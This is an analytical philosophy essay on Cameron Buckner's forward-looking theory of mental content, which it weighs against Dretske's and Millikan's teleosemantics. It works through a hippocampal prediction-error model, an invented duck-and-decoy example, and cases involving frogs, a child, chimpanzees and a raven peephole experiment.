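# Cameron Buckner's forward-looking theory of content and the representations of learned systems

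## What makes a state about something, and Buckner's case against looking to the past

Cameron Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022) is a philosophy of mind paper about how brain states come to be about things in the world. Buckner argues that what a mental representation is about depends on how its owner would revise it in response to failed predictions. The rival theories he discusses base this on the history of evolution or learning that produced the representation.

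A person who thinks that blossoms are forming is in a mental state about blossoms. Philosophers call what a representation is about its *content*, and the content determines when a use of the representation is correct. The thought is true if blossoms are forming and false if they are not. The *vehicle* is the physical state that carries the content, such as ink on paper for a written sentence or, presumably, a pattern of neural firing for a thought. Neither resembles blossoms, which raises the question of how it gets its content. Readers give the ink its meaning by interpreting it, but interpreting is itself a mental state with content. Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that this leads to a regress unless some states have content without being interpreted. Buckner is one of the naturalists, who hope to explain those states with materials that do not already contain meaning, such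 as causes, statistics, learning and natural selection.

Any such theory has to allow for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that a cat is there. This is *misrepresentation*, the use of a representation when what it is about is absent. The crudest naturalistic theory, on which a state represents whatever always causes it, cannot allow for Joan's mistake. Since a fox has caused her "cat" state, what always causes that state is a cat or a small fox. The theory therefore implies that the state represents a cat or a small fox, which makes Joan's belief correct. By the same reasoning, every other mistake she might make would also count as correct.

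Joan's case is one form of the *indeterminacy problem*, the difficulty of saying why a state means one thing rather than another that occurred alongside it. A theory has to explain why her state means *cat* rather than *cat or small fox* or *furry thing of about that size*. Until it does, we cannot use it to determine whether Joan made a mistake.

### Dretske's recruitment account

Teleosemantics is a family of theories meant to explain misrepresentation in terms of biological function. A function of the pineal gland is to secrete melatonin, and a damaged gland that secretes none still has that function but fails to perform it. Most teleosemanticists explain functions by history. On their view, an organ has the function of doing whatever earlier organs of its type did that led selection to keep them. If a representation gets its content from a function of this sort, it misrepresents when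 it fails to perform that function. Buckner calls theories of this kind "backward-looking" because they trace content to the animal's evolutionary or learning history.

His main target is the version that Fred Dretske developed between 1981 and 1988. It starts from *indication*, a statistical link between a neural state N and a condition F. N indicates F when the presence of N makes F certain or at least more likely. The probability of F given N is written P(F|N). Smoke indicates fire, and tree rings indicate growth. Nearly everything indicates something, so indication alone isn't enough for representation.

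*Building Belief*, Stich's (1990) commentary on Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the remaining steps with a rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a bar that delivers food only while a light is on. Before training, the rat already has some perceptual state N that occurs when the light is on, but N doesn't affect whether the rat presses the bar. Over many trials, conditioning makes N a cause of pressing. In Dretske's term, learning has *recruited* N, and it did so because N indicated the light. Dretske proposes that N thereby acquires the function of indicating the light. From then on N represents the light, and an occurrence of N in the dark would be an error.

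Dretske calls N the triggering cause of each press. He calls the fact that N indicated the light the structuring cause, because it explains why N came to control pressing. If this account works, the content of N helps to explain what the rat does.

Dretske came to rely on learning because of a problem with bacteria. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north and so down into the oxygen-free sediment they need. A bar magnet held nearby will lead them up to their deaths. If the function of the magnets is to indicate oxygen-free water, they have misrepresented where it is. If their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, they have made no error. Natural selection favoured the magnets under both descriptions, so it doesn't settle which is right. In 1986 Dretske concluded that determinate content requires a creature that can learn any number of new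 ways to detect the same thing. He later dropped this as a general condition. Buckner, who corresponded with him for years, thinks he was closer to the truth in 1986 than in 1988.

### The dilemma

Buckner's objection turns on how tight the link between N and F has to be while learning goes on. It runs as follows:

1. During learning, indication requires either P(F|N) = 1 or something weaker.
2. If it requires P(F|N) = 1, then F was present every time N occurred during learning, and no use of N in that period was a mistake.
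3. Real animals make mistakes while they learn, and they go on learning.
4. If indication requires something weaker, N can occur without F, and mistakes are possible.
5. But then N indicates several properties at once, and reward does not choose among them.
6. So the theory cannot have both determinate content and a believable account of error.

On the strict reading, a bird's state N means *fly* only if a fly was present each time N occurred in training. The bird can then make errors only after it moves somewhere where other things trigger N. Buckner finds this unrealistic. Animals make mistakes during training, they often settle for a rough correlation when learning a better one would take too much effort, and noisy or deceptive environments seldom offer perfect signals. Learning also has no obvious end. Studies of expertise show that people keep sharpening their discriminations for decades,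 so the period in which error is impossible might last most of a life. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, likewise concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to secure the possibility of misrepresentation.

Dretske could soften the requirement so that the probability must be one only while certain background conditions hold, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation. A fleck of ash that sets off N in bad light then need not count. But he would have to specify those conditions without using the fact that *fly* is the right answer. Even choosing the environment is difficult. Stich imagines a region where foul-tasting monarch butterflies live everywhere, and birds learn to avoid their pattern. Harmless viceroys, which look like monarchs, are common at one end of the region and absent at the other. The birds' internal state indicates *monarch or viceroy* where viceroys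 are common and *monarch* where there are none. What it indicates has to change somewhere in between, and Stich sees no principled place to draw the line.

I think the strict reading is weaker than Buckner suggests. He grants that it gives determinate content, but if P(housefly|N) = 1 then P(fly|N) = 1 as well, because every housefly is a fly. In Stich's Skinner box, the experimenter closes one switch, which turns on the light and closes a second switch connecting the bar to the food. The rat's state therefore correlates perfectly with the light, with both switches, and with the fact that pressing will now produce food. Stich could not see how the notion of function would pick one of these as the state's content, and perfect correlation does not pick one either.

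Buckner takes the ambiguity in "indication" from Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose *Indication and adaptation* (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation and function fails. Whether Dretske ever adopted the weaker notion of indication is debatable. Buckner concedes that Dretske never defined it clearly, and Stich read Dretske's 1988 book as still using the strict one. Other teleosemanticists do use the weaker notion. According to Marc Artiga's *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, they usually require only that the representation raise the probability of what it represents, and that the thing represented matter to the animal's fitness.

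Buckner's example is a bird with a neural state, N, that controls its feeding movements. During learning, N indicates *housefly*, *fly*, *prey* and *small, dark, moving speck* to differing degrees. Buckner gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose N occurs 100 times in training and the bird pecks each time. It pecks at 60 houseflies, 20 other flies, 10 other insects and 8 flecks of ash, and twice at nothing. All the insects are small, dark, moving and edible.

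| Candidate content F | P(F\|N) | Chance of food when F is present | Chance of food when F is absent | Pecks that count as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housefly | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 40 |
| Fly | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 20 |
| Prey | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10 |
| Small, dark, moving speck | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 2 |

All four properties are correlated with food. The connection from N to pecking grows stronger because 90 pecks in 100 produced a meal, and that number is the same whether we describe the meals as prey or as houseflies and other things. A theorist could add a rule for choosing among the properties, but the reward does not supply one. Choosing the property with the highest P(F|N) selects the speck over the other three, but the same rule would rank *speck or nothing there* higher still, at 1.00, since adding an alternative can never lower a probability. Choosing the property that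 best separates meals from misses selects prey, but *nutritious thing* separates them equally well.

As the last column shows, the same 100 pecks contain 40 mistakes or 2, depending on the content we assign. Dretske recognized that without a determinate function, one can always excuse a system's errors by changing what it was supposed to indicate. So the weaker reading, which was meant to allow for misrepresentation, puts that possibility at risk again.

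A defender of Dretske could reply that, on his theory, N's content depends on which indicated fact *explains* the recruitment of N, and explanation is more selective than correlation. Ash never fed the bird, which seems enough to rule out the speck, but housefly, fly and prey remain as candidates. This appeal to explanation is also the starting point of theories that Buckner does not examine.

### Replies from the backward-looking side

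In his abstract, Buckner presents the tension as a problem for backward-looking views generally, but his argument is about Dretske. In the first footnote, he sets aside Ruth Millikan's theory, one of the most influential backward-looking views, as too complex to discuss in the space available.

Millikan distinguishes the system that produces a representation from the system that uses it, its consumer. The representation's content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the usual way on the past occasions that mattered for selection or learning. Papineau, who defends a similar view, illustrates this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. One call makes the monkeys look up. Even if clouds and aeroplanes set off the great majority of these calls, the call would still mean *eagle*, because looking up helps only when there is an eagle.

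This avoids the first half of the dilemma completely. False alarms are still errors even if P(eagle|call) is very low, during learning or at any other time. It also solves part of the second half, since the strength of a correlation no longer decides the content. The bird's feeding system needed food, so the content doesn't include the ash.

There is still a choice among several descriptions of the food. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, separates the question of where along the causal chain the content lies (the insect, the light from it, the pattern on the retina) from the question of which property of the insect it concerns. He thinks Millikan answers the first question but not the second. Being a mosquito, being nutritious and being small enough to catch can all help explain why a dragonfly's hunting succeeded.

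Papineau's remedy is to look for the function specific to each component. The heart's function is to pump blood, and if that blood carries no oxygen, the lungs may be at fault. Similarly, a prey-catching system has performed its function once it has caught the insect, whatever the stomach does next. This rules out *stomach filler* and *nutrient source* as contents, but it does not obviously decide between *fly* and *housefly*, since both describe the same catch.

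Artiga keeps Millikan's framework but adds that, of the properties that explain the consumer's past success, the content is the one that best explains why the others occur together. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, the content would be *mosquito*, because being a mosquito explains being small, winged and nutritious, while being small doesn't explain the other properties. Real dragonflies also eat aphids and leafhoppers, and Artiga accepts that the content is then somewhat disjunctive, something like *aphid or mosquito or leafhopper*. The proposal would give a similar answer for the bird in the table, which also has a mixed diet. This leaves some indeterminacy, but much less than Buckner's example suggests.

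For Karen Neander, by contrast, a perceptual state represents what selection shaped the perceptual system to respond to, and a system can only have been selected for sensitivities it had. A visual system that responds to size, darkness and motion, but not to nutritional value, represents something small, dark and moving. This content is determinate and still allows for error, for instance when brain damage makes an animal strike at something large and looming. But on this account, a healthy bird that pecks at ash has made no perceptual mistake. Anyone who thinks the bird has made one will find the account too modest. Neander offers it only for sensory and perceptual representations, not for concepts generally.

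Millikan's approach has the opposite problem. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which acquire a liking for red things and so climb hills at dawn to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from their predators, the snorf, and the trait spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, their inner state means something like *no snorf this way*, even if no living kimu could recognise a snorf. Pietroski took this as a refutation of the theory. Papineau replies that this reading sounds absurd only because we imagine the kimu with a general-purpose visual system. If the state does nothing except trigger avoidance, he argues, the reading is natural enough.

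So the dilemma works against a theory that gets content from correlation plus reward, but not against these other theories. Millikan, Papineau and Artiga do not need perfect correlation at any stage, and Neander gets determinacy from causal sensitivity. Their theories have real difficulties, because they leave some indeterminacy or assign contents that strike people as wrong, but they do not face the forced choice that Buckner describes.

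Buckner has another objection that applies to some of them. A reviewer suggested that theories that seek the best explanation of past success, such as Nicholas Shea's, might do better than his own. Buckner answered that cognitive science should not assign an animal contents finer than it could learn to discriminate, even with ample evidence of its mistakes, because no experiment on the animal's behaviour could settle a dispute about such contents. Neander's modest contents easily meet this requirement, but *no snorf this way* does not if the kimu can never learn to tell where the snorf are.

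## How the forward-looking theory fixes content

Buckner bases his own theory on that requirement. If an animal's contents should be no finer than the differences it could learn to detect, it makes sense to look for them in its capacity to learn. A state in a bird's brain may currently respond to a rough mixture of cues only loosely tied to flies. If the bird can notice its failures and adjust the mixture, the adjustments will probably make the state track one particular property more closely. Buckner holds that the state is already about that property before the bird has finished learning.

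Buckner limits this proposal to one kind of content. Like Godfrey-Smith and Shea, he doubts that a single criterion covers everything cognitive scientists call a representation, so he sorts contents into tiers by how flexible the process behind them is. Tier 1 content comes from natural selection and supports inborn, fairly rigid responses. Tier 2 content comes from simple conditioning of the sort Dretske described. Tier 3 content requires learning from *prediction error*, the difference between the input a system predicted and the input it received. A possible Tier 4, which he only sketches, adds language and social learning.

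The theory covers Tier 3 and assigns contents to whole animals rather than to parts of their brains. The error signal must come from the animal's own input, because a teacher who marked each answer right or wrong would already have to know what the animal's states were about, which is what the theory has to explain.

### The hippocampal model

Buckner explains the mechanism with a fairly old, simple model of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. In *Adaptive Stimulus Representations*, Gluck and Myers proposed that this region builds new representations, which other regions then adopt. Their main test case is the rabbit's blink. A puff of air to the eye makes a rabbit blink, and if a tone repeatedly comes just before the puff, the rabbit learns to blink at the tone.

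The model contains two artificial neural networks. One stands for the cerebellum or cortex and can link a tone to a blink, but it cannot form new internal representations by itself. The other stands for the hippocampal region and is a *predictive autoencoder*. It receives signals for the tone, any other cues and the surroundings, and passes them through a narrow middle layer, called the hidden layer. From the activity there it has to reconstruct all the signals and also predict the puff. Learning goes as follows:

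1. The input produces a pattern of activity in the hidden layer.
2. From that pattern, the network computes an expected value x̂ᵢ for each signal i.
3. It compares these values with the actual ones, xᵢ. A common measure of the total error is the sum of the squared differences, Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².
4. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each connection contributed to the error, and changes each connection's weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

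Buckner describes the network as predicting the next state of its input from the previous one, which goes slightly beyond the original model. Gluck and Myers train their network to reproduce the cues of the current trial, along with the puff, and they leave out real-time effects. The difference matters little to Buckner's theory, which requires only an error that the system can compute from its own input.

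*Predictive differentiation*, one of two pressures that shape the hidden patterns, pushes apart the patterns for inputs that predict different outcomes. Buckner illustrates this with William James, who at first could hardly tell claret from Burgundy. With practice, the slight differences that predicted the label came to seem large to him.

*Redundancy compression* makes the hidden-layer patterns for inputs that predict the same outcome more similar. It arises because the hidden layer has fewer nodes than the input, so patterns have to share nodes. Separating one pair of patterns disturbs others that use the same nodes and raises their errors. The network can limit these errors by merging patterns whose differences predict nothing. James made a similar point when he asked whether we would distinguish coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold.

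Representations can merge quickly. Surprise triggers the release of acetylcholine, a chemical that briefly makes the hippocampus and cortex easier to modify. Buckner suggests that this is how Oedipus could merge his representations of Jocasta and of his mother almost at once, so that everything he knew about each now applied to the other.

There is reasonable evidence for both pressures. Rabbits that have often heard a tone without a puff are later slower to learn that the tone predicts one. In the model, this delay occurs because compression has merged the tone with the background, and the rabbit has to separate them again. The delay disappears in rabbits with damage to the hippocampal region, and in the model when the hippocampal network is switched off.

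*Cortico-hippocampal interaction and adaptive stimulus representation* (Gluck, Myers and Meeter, 2005) reviews a more telling result, from a test of a prediction about people. Elderly volunteers learned, for example, to choose a black mushroom over a black frame. Those with a shrunken hippocampus learned as quickly as the others. The experimenters then changed the irrelevant feature, colour, so that both shapes were green. The volunteers without shrinkage made few errors, but those with it took about as long to learn as they had the first time, apparently because they had never learned to ignore the colour.

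These experiments support the account of learning, but they don't favour a forward-looking theory of content over a backward-looking one. A teleosemanticist can accept every result. Pain and Mann, for instance, use Millikan's framework to derive the contents of predictions and prediction errors from functions that past selection established.

### Why revisions settle

The forward-looking part of the theory concerns where this revision leads. Features of the world tend to come in clusters, as feathers, quacking and floating do because ducks have all three. The mixtures of features that a state could respond to can be pictured as places on a map, where the height of the ground shows how much prediction error results from tracking each mixture. The mixture that best picks out ducks lies at the bottom of a valley, and learning moves the state downhill.

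Such a valley is an *attractor*. Once a state is on its slopes, the most likely revisions take it further down, because errors prompt revision and become rarer near the bottom. A revision that leads uphill produces more errors and therefore more revision. Buckner calls the most likely series of changes a *revision trajectory*. The state counts as the same vehicle throughout if, after each change, its hidden pattern is the one closest to its pattern before the change. A state halfway between two valleys might split in two, and an unlikely run of revisions might carry a state over a ridge and so change its content. Buckner welcomes these cases as questions for research.

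Buckner expects most attractors in simple animals to correspond to natural kinds, because kinds are stable sources of clustered features. He supports this with Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds rather than a simulation. Gluck and Myers worked with tones, lights and air puffs, so their results don't show whether a similar network exposed to ducks would settle on *duck* or on a less tidy mixture that predicted nearly as well. Buckner's theory yields the contents he wants only if such networks settle on the natural kind.

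### The definition

Suppose a representation N now responds to a set of features F, and its owner lives in environment E. The Tier 3 content of N is the property F+ that N would most probably come to indicate better in E, provided that N changes at all and the owner's error-correcting learning works properly.

N is the vehicle, here a cluster of similar hidden patterns. F is the set of features that currently activate N, and F+ is the property associated with the nearest attractor. Misrepresentation is possible because something can have the features in F without having F+. The phrase "most probably" excludes flukes. The definition must include the environment, E, because the same learning system would find different clusters in different surroundings.

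The phrase "properly functioning" excludes revisions that come from a fault. A head injury might push N towards almost anything, and we wouldn't want the injury to determine what N meant all along. The clause "if it is revised at all" covers states that never actually change. An animal may die tomorrow, or its N may already have stopped causing errors. N still has a content in both cases, because the definition concerns where revision would lead. Even with this clause, an animal that is unable to revise has no Tier 3 contents.

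"Indicate better" cannot pick out F+ by itself, because a state that improves at detecting ducks will usually improve at detecting birds as well, as with houseflies and flies. The attractor has to determine which property is F+. A state that covered all birds would predict quacking badly, so differentiation would separate ducks from gulls. This is an advance on a rule based only on correlation and reward. But if two properties always occur together in E, such as being a duck and having a duck's skeleton, they share an attractor, and the theory cannot determine which one the state represents. Buckner could accept that result wherever the animal could not learn the difference either.

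### A duck and a decoy

Buckner's example is an animal that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. He gives no figures, so the ones here are invented, and the rule for activating N is much simpler than a real network's. Suppose N becomes active when the weights of the features present add up to at least 0.7. The weights are 0.5 for a duck's shape, 0.3 for floating, 0.1 for feathers and 0.1 for quacking. The decoy has the shape and floats, which gives 0.8, so N becomes active. The animal now expects the other things that have accompanied N's activation in the past.

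| Feature | Predicted | Observed | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck's shape | 1.0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| Floating | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Feathers | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Quacking | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |

The squared differences add up to 1.31, whereas a real, quacking duck would have produced 0.11. The system registers an error, but it cannot tell from the total what the object is or which change would help. It could move weight to feathers and quacking, or to floating.

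| What the animal meets | Total before | More weight on feathers and quacking (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | More weight on floating (0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Silent duck on the water | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Quacking duck on land | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With more weight on feathers and quacking, N ignores the decoy and still responds to both ducks. Giving more weight to floating instead would make N miss the duck on land and still respond to the decoy, so further errors would follow. If most lasting revisions reduce errors, as the first does, N is being revised towards *duck*. According to the theory, N therefore already meant *duck* when the decoy triggered it, and the animal made a mistake.

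### Three objections

Buckner answers three objections to this account. The most serious is that the theory is circular, because it explains content by the correction of errors, and an error seems to be a failure to match the content. He replies that the system compares predicted lower-tier features with observed ones, and never compares N with its forward-looking content. The decoy example supports this reply, since one can calculate 1.31 without knowing that N means *duck*.

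The reply works, but Buckner overstates it when he writes that the system revises its representations only when they misrepresent. In the example, a silent duck on the water produces an error of 0.51 even though N is correct, while a decoy with real feathers and a loudspeaker would lead N to be mistaken with hardly any error. Elsewhere he describes prediction error as evidence of misrepresentation, which is more accurate.

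A broader charge of circularity concerns the lower tiers. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics and predictive processing both rely, at some step, on a system that already represents things, and so cannot explain how representation first arises. Buckner does build Tier 3 from states that he credits with Tier 1 or Tier 2 contents, though he may not need to. The subtraction in the first table uses signals that go along with feathers and quacking, and these only need to indicate those features statistically, as smoke indicates fire. Wu would still ask when a system that merely processes such signals begins to use them as being *about* something. Buckner would have to answer that this happens when the system's own errors start to guide revision, and Wu could fairly demand an argument for that.

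The objection about backwards causation is easier to answer. Even if content depends on future revisions, the future does not influence today's error signal, because the system uses only its present input and predictions, as the example shows. A glass is fragile now because it would break if someone dropped it, and no future breakage has to cause that fragility. The content of N is a similar fact about what would happen. Ducks also play an ordinary causal role, since they are the reason that feathers and quacking go together.

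Finally, a critic might say that the theory makes correctness arbitrary, because whatever change the system makes becomes the right one. Buckner replies that a particular revision can be wrong, and that wrong revisions tend to cause more errors and so do not last, as the column for floating shows. This answers the objection as stated, but it doesn't show that a stable result is always correct. If decoys are rare and harmless, the network may lose more by devoting hidden nodes to the difference than it gains in accuracy, and compression may leave ducks and decoys merged permanently. By the definition, N would then mean *duck or decoy*, and the animal would never have been wrong. Some will find that reasonable, while others will think the animal stopped improving too soon.

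### History and environment

Few philosophers have criticised Buckner's paper directly in print. The closest published objection is in Hundertmark's *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023), which criticises theories by Timothy Schroeder, Bence Nanay and Mark Bauer. All three theories try to replace history with *dispositions*, or tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. Schroeder's theory is the most like Buckner's. It requires that the system producing a representation tends to change that representation when it doesn't match what it represents.

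Hundertmark points out that a visual system cannot correct itself in a dark room. If content depends on actual conditions, the system's states lose their contents there, although people in the dark can still have visual images and hallucinations. A defender can reply that the system *would* correct itself under standard conditions. But those seem to be the conditions in which eyes, nerves and surroundings all work together as designed, and an organism's design plausibly comes from natural selection. So content is either too unstable or depends on history after all. Hundertmark holds that this problem affects any theory that bases content on dispositions to self-correct, if their exercise depends on the wider environment, as it appears to on Buckner's definition.

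The problem lies in the words "properly functioning". Suppose someone's hippocampus is destroyed, and their old representations remain but can no longer change through this kind of learning. If the person still has thoughts about ducks with Tier 3 content, it must be because a healthy system would revise them in a certain way. The theory then needs a standard for what makes a system healthy. Garson, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, considers the view that a part malfunctions when it cannot do what others of its type typically do. If every heart failed at once, failing would become typical, and no heart would count as faulty. He concludes that "typical" has to cover a long stretch of the past, which makes this standard historical too.

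Buckner could accept that a history of selection determines what it is for the learning system to work properly, while future revision determines which property N is about. That would still be a distinctive theory, and it would fit his own account of Tier 1. But it would bring him closer to Dan Ryder, who also bases content on neurons that discover clusters of correlated properties. Buckner distances himself from Ryder because Ryder derives the neurons' functions from their past. It would also mean denying Tier 3 contents to Swampman, an imaginary creature that forms by chance as an exact physical copy of a person. Many who reject historical theories do so because of this case.

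Buckner could also treat proper functioning as only a present ability to reduce prediction error. Swampman's representations would then have content immediately, but those of the patient with the damaged hippocampus might lose theirs.

The environment causes similar trouble. Suppose an animal lives on a pond where 2 in every 100 duck-like objects are decoys, and someone moves it to a pond where 90 in 100 are decoys, all with feathers and loudspeakers. On the old pond, revision would probably have led N to *duck*. On the new one it may well lead to *duck or decoy*, because the difference now predicts so little. If E is wherever the animal happens to be, the move changed N's meaning without changing anything in the animal's brain. This is a forward-looking version of Stich's difficulty about where monarch territory ends, which counted against Dretske.

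Taking E to be the animal's natural habitat would prevent this, but Garson argues that natural habitat is also a historical notion. If the Arctic ice melted quickly, the polar bear's natural habitat would still be the ice for some time, presumably because the species recently did well there.

The scientist could choose E instead, perhaps as the setting of a planned experiment. Buckner wants a theory that helps researchers design tests, so this suits him in one way, but it makes content depend partly on what the researcher wants to know, which is awkward for a naturalist. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, are more comfortable with that sort of result because they treat representations as scientifically useful fictions, though ones tied to the organism's own internal states. Buckner wants the animal itself to determine what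 its states are about, so he needs a way to specify E that depends on neither the researcher nor the past, and the definition does not supply one.

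## The theory tested on frogs, children, chimpanzees and ravens

Buckner tests his definition on creatures that differ in how well they can correct themselves. The frog is the least flexible of these, and philosophers of content have discussed it for decades. A frog flicks its tongue at a passing fly but also at a small pellet, so the state that controls the tongue might mean *fly*, *fly or pellet*, or *small, dark, moving speck*.

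Drawing on Neander's work, Buckner supposes that frogs keep snapping at pellets no matter how often the pellets turn out not to be food. If so, experience would never make the frog's internal state track flies any better, and the state has no Tier 3 content. Buckner puts the point as "fool me once, shame on you; fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents", and he treats the bacteria with magnets the same way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew a similar contrast in 1990. Fodor sometimes swatted at things that only looked like flies, but he could discover his mistake and recover, whereas "frogs have no way at all of telling flies from bee-bees".

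He gave a slightly different answer in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 142 Cameron Buckner* (2022). If we are unsure what the frog's state means, he said, we should give the frog plenty of flies and pellets and watch what it does. If it never stops eating the pellets, its state means something that covers both, such as *small, dark, moving speck*. In his paper's terms, this would have to be a lower-tier content. But the definition covers only Tier 3 and doesn't determine which lower-tier content the frog has, so Buckner has mainly moved the old puzzle about the frog outside his theory.

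### Creatures that cannot improve

Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski also connect representation with error correction. As Buckner describes their view, the animal only has to detect its error, whereas Buckner also requires that it tend to become less likely to repeat the error. A frog that spat out every pellet but snapped at the next one as eagerly as before would detect that something went wrong, but it would have no Tier 3 content.

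Buckner needs the stronger condition because he identifies content by the direction of revision. A bad taste shows that the frog's snap failed, but not whether the frog's state was about flies, food or soft things. But suppose someone with severe amnesia mistakes the same decoy for a duck every morning, sees up close that it is plastic, and forgets by the next day. It's hard to deny that this person makes a mistake about ducks and notices it, even though the mistake never becomes rarer. This case is a problem for Buckner's condition, and Bielecka and Miłkowski's handles it more easily.

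Ryder and Shea don't require future improvement either. They look for a state's content in what explains how it settled into its present role. An explanation of this general kind could give the frog's state the content *fly*, even if no frog could learn to refuse a pellet, because snapping spread among the frog's ancestors by getting them flies to eat.

Buckner denies that a creature could aim at something it can never learn to track, because he won't assign contents finer than an animal could learn to discriminate. He told the podcast Brain Inspired that anyone who gives the frog contents beyond its learning abilities will predict that it avoids pellets it actually keeps eating.

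But Ryder and Shea need not predict that. They can say that *fly* explains why frogs have the reflex, while the limits of a frog's eyesight explain why it misfires. Buckner recognises that Ryder assigns contents to explain how a state became stable, whereas he himself assigns them to predict what its owner will do next. We can't determine from the frog's behaviour which purpose matters more.

The podcast's host asked Buckner about an old man next door whom nobody can teach anything. Buckner accepted that such a man would at least have different contents from a more flexible person, because what counts is how someone is now disposed to learn, not what they will learn. This is awkward because the theory may imply that if a stubborn birdwatcher and a teachable one both call the same decoy a duck, they have different thoughts and only the teachable one is wrong.

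### The child and the tiger

Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw her first tiger at the zoo and exclaimed, "Look at the big kitty!" Buckner thinks it more natural to say that she meant *cat* and made a mistake than to say that she did not yet have the concept *cat* and had only something like *cat or tiger or lion or dog on a dark night*. She already knew a lot about domestic cats, and the tiger misled her because it had the fur, whiskers and tail she had learned to expect. Like most children, she would eventually learn to tell cats from tigers by giving more weight to differences that had seemed slight. Adults make much the same mistake when they first see an ocelot or a civet.

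He offers this as a case that backward-looking theories get wrong, since she had never been any better at distinguishing cats from tigers. Dretske's strict theory can allow for her error if she had met only domestic cats at home, because her state was then perfectly correlated with cats while she learned, and the zoo was a new environment in which she could go wrong. However, her state was just as perfectly correlated with *feline*, and a tiger is a feline, so on that reading she made no mistake. The forward-looking theory has an advantage only if correction would lead her to *cat* rather than *feline*.

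A reviewer wondered whether it might lead her to *tiger* instead. Buckner replies that it could, depending on what her representation responds to now and on where she lives. If she has a cat at home and visits the zoo once a year, the most likely revision is presumably towards *cat*. Her representation might also be balanced between the two and split, perhaps at age three but not at five. It's unclear what "kitty" would have meant before such a split, because a representation being revised towards two properties has no single F+.

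An adult presumably corrected the child by saying "tiger", and that adult looks like the outside teacher that the theory excludes. Buckner could reply that the word is just more sensory input, and that the child expected to hear "kitty" but heard something else, much as William James tried to predict the label on a wine. But then other people's speech is part of the environment that fixes the content of her representation. If the adults around her used one word for all felines, she might be on her way to representing *feline* instead.

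### What a rival can see

That complication doesn't arise for animals without language. Buckner's main test comes from a long dispute over whether any of them have a *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states to others.

In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues put a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one on opposite sides of an enclosure. As Buckner describes the experiment, some of the food lay in the open and some behind a barrier that hid it from the dominant. The experimenters raised the doors, giving the subordinate a small head start. Subordinates tended to take the food that the dominant couldn't see, which lowered their risk of a beating.

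Some researchers concluded that the subordinate represents what its rival sees. Sceptics replied that it may represent only the rival's *line of gaze*, the line from the head or eyes to the first opaque object. A chimpanzee that avoids food at the end of such a line will behave just like one that understands seeing. The philosopher Robert Lurz calls this the logical problem, and according to a review of his book in American Scientist, he found that none of the experiments he surveyed had solved it. In *Animal mindreading*, Heyes (2015) wrote that the research programme seemed to be in trouble and that many former enthusiasts had become sceptical.

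Buckner noticed that the two sides agreed about what the animals had done but couldn't agree on an experiment that would decide between them. He concluded that they disagreed partly about what it takes to represent something. He thought some sceptics set the standard too high, because people can't observe minds directly either and have to rely on outward signs.

In Buckner's terms, line of gaze is F and seeing is F+. If an animal represents only line of gaze, it has no reason to connect seeing with a sign that doesn't involve gaze. If it represents seeing, it should be able to learn new signs of seeing and apply what it already knows to them.

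### The raven experiment

Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, used a peephole as the new sign. Buckner thus helped produce the main evidence for his theory. Ravens hide spare food, and other ravens steal it. When a rival is watching, a raven finishes hiding its food sooner and returns less often to improve the hiding place, probably because touching it would draw attention.

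Ten hand-raised ravens in Austria hid cheese and dog food in one of two adjoining rooms. The wall between the rooms had two windows with wooden covers, and each cover had a peephole that could open separately.

| Condition | Window covers | Peepholes | What was in the next room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Open | Closed | Ravens that the subject could see and hear |
| Non-observed | Closed | Closed | Ravens that the subject could only hear |
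| Peephole | Closed | One open | No raven, but a hidden loudspeaker playing raven sounds |

Before the peephole trials, the experimenters trained ten birds to steal food they had seen being hidden through a peephole. A person in the next room called the bird's name, showed it cheese through the hole, and buried the cheese in the sand while the bird watched. The person then opened the door and let the bird search. To pass, a bird had to find the food within 30 seconds twice in a row, on two consecutive days. Nine birds passed, and the tenth seemed afraid of the peepholes. None of them had hidden food near an open peephole before the test.

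Each of the nine birds had four observed trials, four non-observed trials and two peephole trials. In the peephole condition, the birds finished hiding their food sooner than in the non-observed condition (P = 0.012) and returned less often to improve the hiding places (P = 0.024). Bugnyar and colleagues found no significant difference between the peephole and observed conditions. That doesn't show that the birds treated the two alike, especially since the sample was small and the P value for hiding time was 0.08.

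The experiment had no condition with recorded sounds and closed peepholes, so the birds might have been reacting to something odd about the recordings. Bugnyar and colleagues reply that this should have made them cautious in general, but the ravens went back to look at their hidden food about equally often in every condition and changed only the behaviour that might help a thief. This is a good reply, though it doesn't fully make up for the missing control. A smaller problem is that during training a person who handled food had appeared behind the peephole, though no raven ever had, so the birds may have learned to be careful about food when they heard someone behind an open hole.

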